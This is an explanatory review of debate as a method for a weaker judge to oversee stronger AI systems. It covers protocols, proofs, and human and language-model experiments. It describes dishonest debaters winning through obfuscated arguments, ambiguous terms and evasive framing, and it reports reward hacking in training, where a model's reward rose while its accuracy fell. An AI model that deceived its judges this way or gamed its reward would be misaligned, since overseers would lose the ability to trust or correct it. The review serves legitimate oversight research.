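# What it would take for language models to implement debate: capability, reliability and evaluation

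## What is debate, and what would language models have to do in it?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot reliably answer or check by themselves. Two AI models, the debaters, argue about an answer in front of a judge, whose verdict decides which of them earns a reward. The judge may be a person or another model, and is usually less capable or less informed than the debaters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea. Debate is one of several scalable oversight methods, which aim to let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system.

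### Why human feedback stops working

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback to train language models to behave as people want. People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. In a newer variant, an AI model does the rating. Both versions rely on the rater being able to tell good work from bad.

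Irving and colleagues sorted tasks by how well that assumption holds. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying a picture or picking up a block. For others, a person can only recognize success, as with someone who cannot make a robot do a backflip but can tell when it has done one well. In harder tasks, the answer may have flaws too subtle for the rater to notice. In the hardest, the rater cannot assess even a criticism of the answer, because the criticism may itself contain a mistake. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) described why people struggle to judge answers. People answer quickly and with bias. Few know enough about both medicine and law to say whether an injury was malpractice, and designing the best transit system for a city takes more computation than anyone can do unaided.

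Raters' mistakes do more damage in training than in ordinary grading, because training rewards the model for exploiting them. If raters tend to prefer flattery, the model learns to flatter. This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the task better. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed it at Google DeepMind when they trained a model on competition-style mathematics with a smaller, weaker model as the only source of reward. The reward kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. The researchers could see the fall only because they had the correct answers, which they kept out of training. Nobody has the correct answers to the questions where overseers most need help.

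Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect human feedback to become hard to use once AI systems match or exceed people on a wide range of tasks. They examine the remedy proposed in 2018, which is to have a second system of similar strength point out the first one's flaws.

### The game

In the game that Irving and colleagues defined, two debaters receive a question and each states an answer. Their answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, then picks a winner. The judge's instruction could be as simple as choosing whoever said the most useful true thing. The payoff is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from going easy on its opponent.

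Training consists of playing this game many times. One network can play both sides, which is called self-play. This keeps the opponents evenly matched and makes the task harder as the network improves. Programs for chess and Go reached superhuman strength this way. Since human time is expensive, a model trained on a sample of human verdicts can judge most of the games. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate, because training against an opponent has already shaped its answers.

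Debate depends on the claim that, in this kind of game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. "AI safety via debate" presents this as an empirical claim. If it holds, the hope is that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone. A theorem from complexity theory supports the idea for perfect players and an idealized judge, but it does not establish what happens with language models and people.

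"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped reading here would pick it. Alice objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, she loses. The debate has narrowed from a comparison of all the destinations in the world to the processing time of a passport application, which the judge can look up. Bob's last claim is a leaf claim, meaning one that ends a chain of disagreement and is small enough for the judge to check directly. The name comes from picturing all possible arguments about a question as a branching tree.

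The debaters never discuss most of that tree. Neither mentions Bali's beaches or the mild Alaskan summer, and Alice can't change her answer to Hawaii halfway through, since switching counts as conceding. The judge can still learn something about the whole tree from this one path, because Alice was free to attack wherever she thought Bob was weakest. If her best objection failed, her other objections would probably have failed too. That inference depends on how good Alice is at finding objections. If she had overlooked a fatal problem with Bali, the judge would have confidently reached the wrong conclusion.

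Counting gives a more exact example of this narrowing. Suppose a debater claims that there are seven prime numbers below 16, when there are six. The rules require it to split the claim into two halves that add up to seven. The true counts are four primes below 8 and two from 8 to 15, so at least one half must be false. Say the debater gives four and three. The opponent challenges the second half, the debater has to split that one as well, and each further split halves the range that contains the error. After four splits the debater must claim that a single number, perhaps 15, is prime, and the judge can check this by dividing it by three. Irving and colleagues described this debate for ranges of any size. Doubling the range adds only one split, so thirty splits cover about a billion numbers, and the judge only has to add up pairs of counts and test one number at the end.

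Few real arguments divide this neatly. Beth Barnes, who had run debate experiments with human players at OpenAI, described a difficult case on AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research. A model may reach a conclusion by a rule of thumb because that rule worked across all its training data. The conclusion may well be correct, but it has no small part that a judge could inspect, so checking it would mean going through the data again.

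### Training, testing and consultancy

Barnes also explained why debate is primarily a training method. She said a single transcript gives little reason to trust the winner, because the verdict counts as evidence only if the loser raised the criticisms that mattered. Training is supposed to make the loser raise them. Debate can also be used to answer one question at a time, with ordinary models prompted to play the roles. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) studied this second use in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, making about five million model calls without training any debater. They offered the results as a proxy for training and acknowledged the gap between the two, since a model prompted to play a role may behave quite differently from one that has learned from thousands of verdicts what wins.

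"Debate" also refers to a technique in which several copies of a model discuss a question and take a majority vote. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, distinguish this technique from debate before a judge, which aims to get an accurate verdict from someone who knows less than the debaters.

Researchers usually test whether the opponent contributes anything by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and, in many versions, the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to the everyday situation of deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer. Results depend heavily on who picks the answer the model defends. Some experimenters assign sides, so a consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, while others let the model choose its side and defend the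 answer it would have given anyway.

In a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, a consultant allowed to choose which answer to defend chose correctly on 88% of questions about a text that the judge could not see, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions involving images. A judge who always believed the consultant would therefore score between 71% and 88%, but exactly 50% with a consultant whose sides were assigned. Beating consultancy with assigned sides is thus a modest achievement, as Kenton and colleagues noted. Letting the consultant choose gives better scores, but the judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong, so training a model on their verdicts would reinforce its existing mistakes.

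In the 2018 game, the debaters choose their sides, so neither has to lie. Experimenters often assign one debater the false answer anyway, because two truthful debaters wouldn't test whether the judge can catch a liar. In a more recent format, a proposer answers the question and a critic assesses or attacks the answer. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer, but in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training runs, the critic gets more reward the less the judge accepts the solution, however good the solution is.

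The judge can also be weaker than the debaters in different ways. In a hidden-text test, only the debaters can read the source. In other experiments, everyone sees the same material, but the judge is a less capable model. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving asked, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" A debater can supply missing information by quoting the right passage, but a judge who cannot follow the reasoning needs a different kind of help. Success when the judge lacks information is therefore weak evidence that debate will work when the judge lacks ability.

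### What the models of 2018 and 2022 lacked

No language model could play this game when its inventors proposed it. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post announcing the idea, called the language modeling of the day insufficient, so the inventors used images instead. Their judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Given six random non-black pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Two players who could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit declared in advance. The honest player won 88.9% of these games. When the dishonest player did not have to declare a digit, and so could change its claim during the game, the figure dropped to 74.4%. The drop suggests that holding debaters to what they have said helps the honest side. But the experiment is weak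 evidence about argument, because a revealed pixel cannot be false and the players were a search procedure that did not need to understand anything.

In MIT Technology Review's *How can we be sure AI will behave?*, the computer scientist Ariel Procaccia objected that debaters might already need a solid grasp of human values to argue about them in terms a person could follow, though the training was partly meant to give them that grasp. A year after the proposal, Irving said in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019) that machines might manage shallow debates, with an answer and a single counterargument. For longer debates, he and Askell proposed using people in place of the models.

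In one of their informal trials with people, two debaters argued a question in theoretical computer science before a lay judge, who misunderstood the question and sided with the dishonest debater. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected a simple mistake. In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout.

By 2022 Irving was at DeepMind, which had language models that could hold a conversation. In an interview that year, AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, he said that the full debate system still did not exist and that long, multi-round debates remained to be built. He presented three recent papers as parts of that system.

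The first concerned finding flaws. Irving's team had one language model write questions designed to trick another into bad behavior. He called this a very primitive form of self-play, since only the attacker learned. He also said an unreliable attacker is still useful, because its failures do little harm and only its successes matter. A critic in a debate has to be more reliable, because it gets only one exchange, and if it misses the flaw, the judge rewards a wrong answer.

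The second paper dealt with evidence. Facts that every judge already knows can't settle most disputes, so the team trained a model to support its answers with word-for-word quotations from web pages. Each quotation the judge can verify could serve as a leaf claim. Irving did not think one quotation was enough, and wanted an opponent to be able to respond with other quotations.

The third was about uncertainty, and he reported a partly negative result. The team wanted to identify the cases where a model of human ratings was uncertain, so that they could use scarce human time on them. The model's overall confidence was about right, but it could not distinguish uncertainty that more data would remove from uncertainty that no data would remove, such as uncertainty about a coin not yet tossed.

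Irving had also changed his mind about the judge. In the 2018 paper, the judge listens in silence and then decides. By 2022 he thought this was plainly wrong, because people need to ask for clarification and say what they currently believe. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, worried that debaters who learned more about the judge could manipulate the judge better. Irving answered that he would not feel safe if a malicious debater's ignorance of the judge were the only protection. Experiments have so far given his new view little support. The 2024 study left out judges' questions because earlier work had found no benefit from them for human or model judges, and Elasky and colleagues saw no significant effect in a preliminary test. But those experiments used well-posed questions with definite answers, which are less likely to lead to a misunderstanding like the one in the computer science trial.

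Long debates are also still rare. In Google DeepMind's 2026 training runs, the longest debates had a solution, a critique and one rebuttal, and critiques and rebuttals were no longer than 150 words.

Irving assumed that the models would make a rough attempt to play the game. He treated the possibility that a model ignores the game and deceives its overseers as a separate problem, which other researchers were working on.

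Under that assumption, the abilities that debate requires follow from the rules of the game. A debater with a true answer has to argue for it at least as well as an opponent could argue for a false one. When the answer is false, the opponent has to find the step where the argument actually fails. The exchange has to end in evidence that the judge can check, or the verdict will depend on style. The judge has to follow the steps without being swayed by the more eloquent debater. Longer debates and questions from the judge require the same abilities over more turns.

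Debaters also need to know how sure they are. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance and can show that the ignorance is justified. Where an argument combines many weak pieces of evidence, they wanted debaters to state their confidence in each piece. The reward for admitting ignorance has to be balanced carefully, because a game in which pleading ignorance always wins produces no answers. Irving and colleagues pointed out that overseers can easily notice a debater that pleads ignorance too often, but can't distinguish a debater that was right from one that should have pleaded ignorance and met no opponent able to prove it.

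## What must debaters be able to do for honesty to win?

The theorem that supports debate applies to debaters with unlimited computing power. Since 2018, theorists have tried to replace them with debaters whose computing power is limited, as a language model's is, and researchers at OpenAI have tested the game with people. Both groups found ways for a dishonest debater to win, and each remedy requires something specific of a model.

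### What perfect debaters could settle

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, which is the usual theoretical standard for a feasible computation. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a polynomial-time algorithm can check, much as anyone can check a completed sudoku. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Theorists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP. Playing Go perfectly, with a limit on the number of moves, is a PSPACE problem.

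Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle any PSPACE question before a judge limited to polynomial time, if both debaters play perfectly. In a debate where Alice argues for yes with one statement and Bob argues for no with one reply, Alice can be sure of winning only if there is a statement that holds up against every possible reply. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and "for every" to this condition. Complexity theorists already knew how to rewrite any PSPACE question as a chain of this form that ends in a quick test. Alice fills in each "there is", Bob fills in each "for every", and the judge runs the test. If the answer is yes, Alice has a winning choice at every turn, and if it is no, Bob does. Similarly, a novice can judge a game of Go between masters by checking that they follow the rules and counting the score at the end.

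A debater who has a winning choice may still fail to find it, because the search may run through exponentially many continuations. This is no obstacle to debaters with unlimited computation. The judge must also be right about the final test, which corresponds to a leaf claim. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect trainable models to reach all of PSPACE. They also pointed out a gap when every step of a simulation includes some noise. Alice can pick noise that looks plausible at each step but adds up to an outcome that would almost never occur, and Bob may have no single step to object to.

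A judge can decide a debate after reading very little of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. In one of their protocols, Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation and Bob points to a step that he says is wrong. The judge reads the location Bob gives, then looks up the result of that step and its two inputs. For a computation of a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 of them for the location. They proved that for any question debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. These proofs again assume all-powerful debaters. The judge can read so little because Bob has searched the rest of the computation, and if Bob points to a correct step when the error is elsewhere, the judge will not find the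 error from those 23 bits.

### What happened when people played

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI had people play the debaters. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates on questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, which need unfamiliar concepts but little mathematics. One question asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. In each debate, one debater defended the right answer honestly and the other defended a worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They set the bar this high because they were looking for a systematic advantage for honesty, which a small statistical gain over a judge working alone would not have shown.

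The early debates did not come close to that standard. Debaters exchanged free-form messages of up to 350 characters, and workers hired online judged the transcripts, often in a hurry. The results were still unreliable after the team switched to able, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and who spent about an hour on each debate.

In theory the honest debater can steer the debate to the weakest point of a false argument, but in practice the dishonest debater often avoided that point. When asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density, one dishonest debater claimed not to know what "the density varying" meant and asked an unrelated question in return. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered. The dishonest debater could also control the framing by breaking the problem down in a misleading way and then making statements that were each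 true. Honest debaters who spent the debate attacking that framing seemed to do worse than those who got to build a case of their own.

The team responded with a stricter format. Both debaters simultaneously present an argument of two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters, and then object to parts of each other's argument. Each later round concerns a single disputed objection from the round before, and the judge decides the whole debate on the final round. A later version also let debaters contest whether the claims together supported the answer, because a set of true claims can still mislead. To follow these rules, a language model must answer the question its opponent asked and be able to construct an explanation as well as criticize one.

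In debates on narrower questions, the dishonest debater could instead exploit ambiguous terms. One debate was about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice and air together, whose displacement does not increase, or the ice alone, whose displacement increases without necessarily making the water spill. The dishonest debater could therefore claim to have meant the ice alone when the honest debater disputed the increase in displacement, and the ice and air together when the honest debater disputed the spill. The honest debater could sometimes explain this switch to a judge in a few hundred characters, but not reliably. Nor could the judge simply penalize vagueness, because at that length the honest debater was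 vague too.

### Questioning a copy of the opponent

The team's answer was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organizers save a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy does not know which part of the argument has since been attacked. If the copy says "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says the air is included, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge two that conflict. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time unless someone quotes from it.

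Nobody can copy a person, so the human trials needed substitutes for copying, such as letting players go back to an earlier round and commit to a meaning. Language models are easy to copy because one can query the same model with the earlier messages of the debate removed from its context, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) noted in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*.

In theory, cross-examination extends debate beyond PSPACE to the class NEXP, whose problems have solutions that may take exponential time to check. The proof by Barnes and colleagues assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows. The honest debater can then choose its line of attack by predicting how a copy of its opponent will answer, or that the copy will answer inconsistently. This assumption is reasonable in self-play, where one network plays both sides. It would hold less well for debaters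 from two different developers.

Honest debaters also have to be consistent. The rules let a debater ask a copy of its opponent the same question about ten times and show the judge any of the answers. If an honest model gives a stray answer one time in twenty, its opponent would get at least one in about 40% of these sessions and could present it as evidence of lying. A judge who treats any contradiction as proof of dishonesty therefore needs debaters whose answers hardly vary, unless the judge also sees how often each answer came up.

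### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The same research program then ran into a problem it could not solve. Under the rules so far, an argument stands if the opponent cannot show where it fails. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal error that neither side can locate, even when both know that the conclusion is false.

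In the debate about primes below 16, the critic could count to find which half of the false total was wrong. In an example adapted from Barnes and Christiano, the critic cannot do this. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has publicly identified. Exactly one of these primes lies below the number's square root. A dishonest debater claims that neither does. A fast test shows that RSA-2048 is not prime, so both debaters know that the claim is false.

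The dishonest debater now splits the range in two, placing the cut so that the factor is equally likely to be on either side, and claims zero factors in each part. The counts add up, but one of the zeros is false. The critic can't reliably tell which, because that would let it factor RSA-2048, so it guesses and is right half the time. After ten splits there are 1,024 parts and only one is false, so a critic that guesses at every split reaches it about once in 1,024 debates. After twenty splits it does so about once in a million, and narrowing the range to a single number takes about a thousand splits. In almost every debate, the judge therefore checks a true statement, finds nothing wrong and rewards the dishonest debater.

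The method also works without prime numbers. To defend a false claim F, a debater can choose a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false, and which one depends on whether A is true. The debater can then defend each assertion in the same way with a new statement, which leaves four assertions, each with a 25% chance of being the false one. In an ordinary argument, the debater looks for subclaims that sound relevant and would be true about half the time if the answer were wrong.

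Barnes and Christiano did not expect the RSA example to defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is hard and that failing to find a factor therefore means little. The physics debates troubled them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied, and these arguments could not be distinguished from honest ones. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two they wrote out had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the obfuscated arguments, so the evidence that nobody could is weaker than the evidence that the tactic confused the debates.

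Shifting the burden of proof doesn't help. If judges accepted the objection that an argument must contain an error somewhere, a dishonest critic could use it against any long, correct argument. Whether or not the argument is flawed, the judge hears one debater say a flaw is unlikely and the other say it is likely, and every step that anyone checks turns out to be fine.

Experts are vulnerable to this because their knowledge often isn't structured like the arguments they can give. A physicist may be right to be 90% confident in an answer because of concepts and instincts built up over many problems, but can't necessarily use those instincts to find which of 60 small steps in someone else's argument is wrong. The same could be true of a language model that has learned good rules of thumb from data. To be a good critic, a model therefore has to be able to find the error in an argument that takes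 an approach it would never have used, as well as know that the conclusion is false.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also describes the opponent of an obfuscated argument as doing no better than random guessing, and calls finding a way around the problem an active area of research. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, overseers can trust only conclusions whose full supporting argument the debaters could write out and check. This covers far less than PSPACE, where the full argument may be exponentially long.

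### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2023, accepts that limit in return for a guarantee that the honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. It is called doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the judge work efficiently.

In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning in enough detail that a person with a lot of time could check it all. Bob reads it and either accepts it or points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. Because every step is written out, Bob can find an error by reading the text once, whereas in the halving game he has to decide which half of an unwritten argument contains the error. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is, so a rater could help train a model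 that drafts contracts by reading a few sentences from each contract.

A second version allows for variation in human judgments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a model reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study, citing a clear methodological flaw, and predicts that three quarters of people would agree. If Bob disputes the prediction, several raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. But over a thousand steps, errors of a tenth of a percentage point each can add up to a different conclusion. The proof therefore requires that small shifts in people's judgments cause only limited shifts in the conclusion, and the number of judgments needed grows with the square of the conclusion's sensitivity to those shifts. Even then, the honest side is guaranteed only a 60% chance of winning, so overseers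 would have to repeat the debate and take the majority result.

To play this game, a model must write complete arguments that people can follow, read very long ones without missing a bad step, and predict how people would judge each step. The 2023 paper assumes these predictions are very accurate, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that this may overestimate models. They left open what happens if the human judgments are wrong on some questions. A later section discusses how much of that kind of error debate can tolerate.

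Writing everything out also takes a lot of work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that submits a large software change. The model would have to document in advance how and why each part works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism. In the original form of debate, it defends only the function that its critic attacks.

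### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Prover-estimator debate is meant to preserve that efficiency without requiring anyone to find a hidden flaw. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, only assigns each one a probability. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. In the next round, Alice breaks that subclaim down, and in the last round human judgment settles what remains. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she named its direction correctly.

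Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by ten percentage points. If she hides the error again in the next round, his estimate there is off by about one point. Alice earns very little because she cannot point to an estimate that is badly wrong. Bob also gives probabilities for combinations of answers, so he can express the belief that exactly one of the ten is false. Barnes and Christiano had found that they needed something similar, because a debater who can only call two statements 50% likely cannot say that at most one of them is true.

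They also had trouble scoring such estimates. Suppose the honest estimate of a claim is 98% and a dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to the truth, the exaggeration wins 98% of the time. Debaters will report what they believe only if the scoring rule penalizes misplaced confidence heavily enough. In prover-estimator debate, the penalty proportional to the error serves this purpose.

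Letting Bob win through doubt creates the opposite danger, that he can defeat a correct argument. If Alice's conclusion depends on ten subclaims, all of them true, Bob can claim that one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Each estimate is only slightly off, but together they imply that her conclusion is wrong. The protocol therefore protects Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

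An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10, because a 10% doubt about each can make the conclusion certain to fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most published studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of them do, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favorable ones, would have to be flawed to overturn the majority. Bob would need to put a 25% doubt on each favorable study, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are.

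The guarantee also requires that Alice can correctly answer every subclaim her argument might raise. If both conditions hold for nearly all questions, then at equilibrium she answers nearly all of them correctly. If her argument is unstable, she loses even when she is right. A dishonest Alice gains nothing from instability, so it makes debate less useful but not less safe. In principle, developers could tell whether training had worked from Alice's average score, which falls below a known threshold when training fails.

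An earlier preprint of the theorem contained an error in how its main result defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired the error, and became co-authors of the corrected version of July 2026. Buhl and colleagues wrote their 2025 sketch of a safety case with this protocol in mind, though they expected the structure of their argument to suit other protocols.

Three features of the proof matter for training models this way. First, the amount of computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of subclaims per step. For ten subclaims that is about a billion, so each step can have only a few subclaims. Second, the proof shows that a good estimator exists but not how to get one, because it constructs Bob by a procedure that needs the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody could run this procedure. Third, Bob's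 strategy depends on Alice's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has adapted to her.

The prover therefore needs to know the answers to its own subclaims and choose arguments that survive a few mistakes. The estimator needs well-calibrated probabilities, including for claims it cannot resolve. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest taking these from the probabilities a language model assigns to its possible answers, or from how often it gives each answer when sampled repeatedly.

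### Checking a claim at random

A more recent protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), requires less of the critic. Alice states her subclaims and an answer to each. Bob, the critic, can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random for the next round.

Suppose the question is whether most of 99 papers support a statistical assumption, and Alice says that 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, she is wrong about at least 17 of those 66, so a random pick among them has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim. If she says that only 50 papers support it, one bad paper would overturn her conclusion. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so he instead objects that her argument is too sensitive to a single error, and wins. In less symmetrical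 arguments, he can use linear programming, a standard optimization method, to work out how often to pick each subclaim.

For an argument with d layers, this catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three layers, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates would give a 95% chance of catching the error. Checking the whole argument, with 99 subclaims per claim, would mean checking about 970,000 leaf claims. The guarantee holds for each question, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable.

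Bob only needs to understand how Alice's subclaims combine. He no longer has to know which ones are false, or even how likely they are. But Alice still has to be able to answer all of them, and everyone has to agree at the start on a rule for combining them, such as a majority vote. Few disputes outside mathematics and formal reviews come with such a rule, so putting an ordinary argument into this form may itself be hard.

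Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on such problems if its only access to human judgment is to ask for verdicts. The new protocol therefore does not help with fragile arguments. In a long proof where one wrong step invalidates the whole argument, ρ equals the number of subclaims, and random checking takes about as much work as checking every step. A protocol that does better would have to use something besides verdicts, perhaps Bob's own ability to solve the problem. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested a simpler approach in their 2025 paper. Debaters would prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and keep debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

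### Do language models make obfuscated arguments?

The clearest evidence of obfuscation comes from human debaters. In the OpenAI trials, obfuscation appeared in both free-form and structured debates, but its contribution in free-form debates was hard to judge because the dishonest side had so many other tactics. It is not settled whether language models also obfuscate when they debate each other. In an online discussion of the stability requirement, Irving wrote that later experiments on scalable oversight, with or without debate, had been too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem.

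This is unsurprising given their design, because spreading an error thinly takes several layers of subclaims and most debates between models stop after a few short turns. In a hidden-text test, the honest debater can usually quote the passage that refutes a false claim, so it rarely detects that an answer is wrong without also finding the reason. A more informative experiment would use questions that the debaters can answer with confidence by one method while the opposing argument uses another, such as whether a number is composite, which a quick test can show. Irving said that he and his colleagues hoped to build datasets that test for obfuscated arguments and to run more debates with human participants.

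## Is the truth easier for a language model to argue than a falsehood?

All of these protocols work only if a debater with a true answer can win by arguing for it honestly. Only experiments can show whether language models argue better for true answers than for false ones. Training on verdicts rewards whatever the winner did, so if false answers won as often as true ones, debaters would learn to defend either equally well. Telling them to be honest would not help much, since a reward for winning can override an instruction.

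### What honest argument consists of

An honest debater defends the answer it believes, states nothing it knows to be false, does not use true statements to mislead, and concedes when its opponent has refuted it. Experimenters can test each of these separately.

A language model's "belief" here means the answer it gives consistently when it has no side to defend. Experimenters can identify this belief by asking a question several times in different words, then see which side the model takes in a debate and fact-check its statements. To test whether it misleads with true statements, they can give it a fixed set of facts and compare what it writes with and without a reason to persuade. They can also count how often it abandons a position and check whether the abandoned positions are the false ones.

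*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) points out that most debate experiments define lying as defending the answer marked wrong. But a debater that believes the wrong answer is not lying, and may argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the right one. So when the correct side wins an experiment, the reason may be that true answers are easier to defend, or that models are better at defending what they already believe. Only an advantage for true answers would help on questions that the models themselves get wrong.

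### The hidden-text test of 2024

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran the main early test in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two debaters read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words) and argued over a question about it before a judge who could not read the story. One defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. They debated for three rounds, with about 100 words per argument. Software marked each quotation that matched the story, and the researchers told the judge to trust only the marked quotations.

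The researchers varied how persuasive the debaters were without training them. A model wrote several versions of each argument, 16 in the main comparison, and a second model that could not see the story picked the version most likely to convince the judge. This selection never used the correct answers, so it is a small-scale imitation of training on verdicts. They then ran a tournament among 20 debaters built from four language models and rated them with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. Debaters earned higher ratings when they defended the correct answer, and the gap was wider for the more persuasive debaters.

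When two copies of the same model debate, the judge's accuracy equals the correct side's win rate. With GPT-4 Turbo on both sides, the correct side won 76% of debates before a model judge and 88% before human judges. A 76% win rate corresponds to an Elo lead of about 200 points. When judges saw only the question and the two answers, model judges were right 48% of the time and human judges 60%. A model judge that could read the story the question was about was right 92.5% of the time.

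In consultancy with assigned sides, model judges were 54% accurate and human judges 78%. Judges were less accurate when the consultant was more persuasive, the opposite of the effect in debate. Persuasive skill therefore favored the truth only when an equally skilled opponent could answer.

Judges did worse when debaters could argue but not quote, because the debater with the wrong answer could then invent a different story. They did best when debaters could only quote, which suggests that the models' own arguments helped the false side more than the true one. Longer debates did not help. A strong model judge did about as well after six rounds as after one, and a weaker one got worse after two. When human judges erred, it was usually because the honest debater had made a weak case, often by choosing poor quotations.

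Khan and colleagues took this design from Julian Michael and colleagues, who in 2023 had found no benefit when language models debated. Later work has mostly supported the 2024 result in similar settings. Kenton and colleagues' larger study found that debate outperformed consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after advice from a single model, even when they began with strong opinions. Those debaters relied more on evidence than on other persuasion tactics. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls debate promising because of such results, but lists the exploitation of judges as an open problem.

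### What assigned sides do to the measurement

In these experiments half the debaters had to defend a falsehood, whatever they believed. Developers had trained the models to be honest, and Khan and colleagues noticed that debaters often conceded when assigned the wrong answer. The researchers made this less common by choosing tempting wrong answers and adjusting the instructions. Even so, some of the 76% may reflect a reluctance to lie, or a lack of practice at it, rather than any weakness in false arguments. Training to win would remove the reluctance. Khan and colleagues said it was unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

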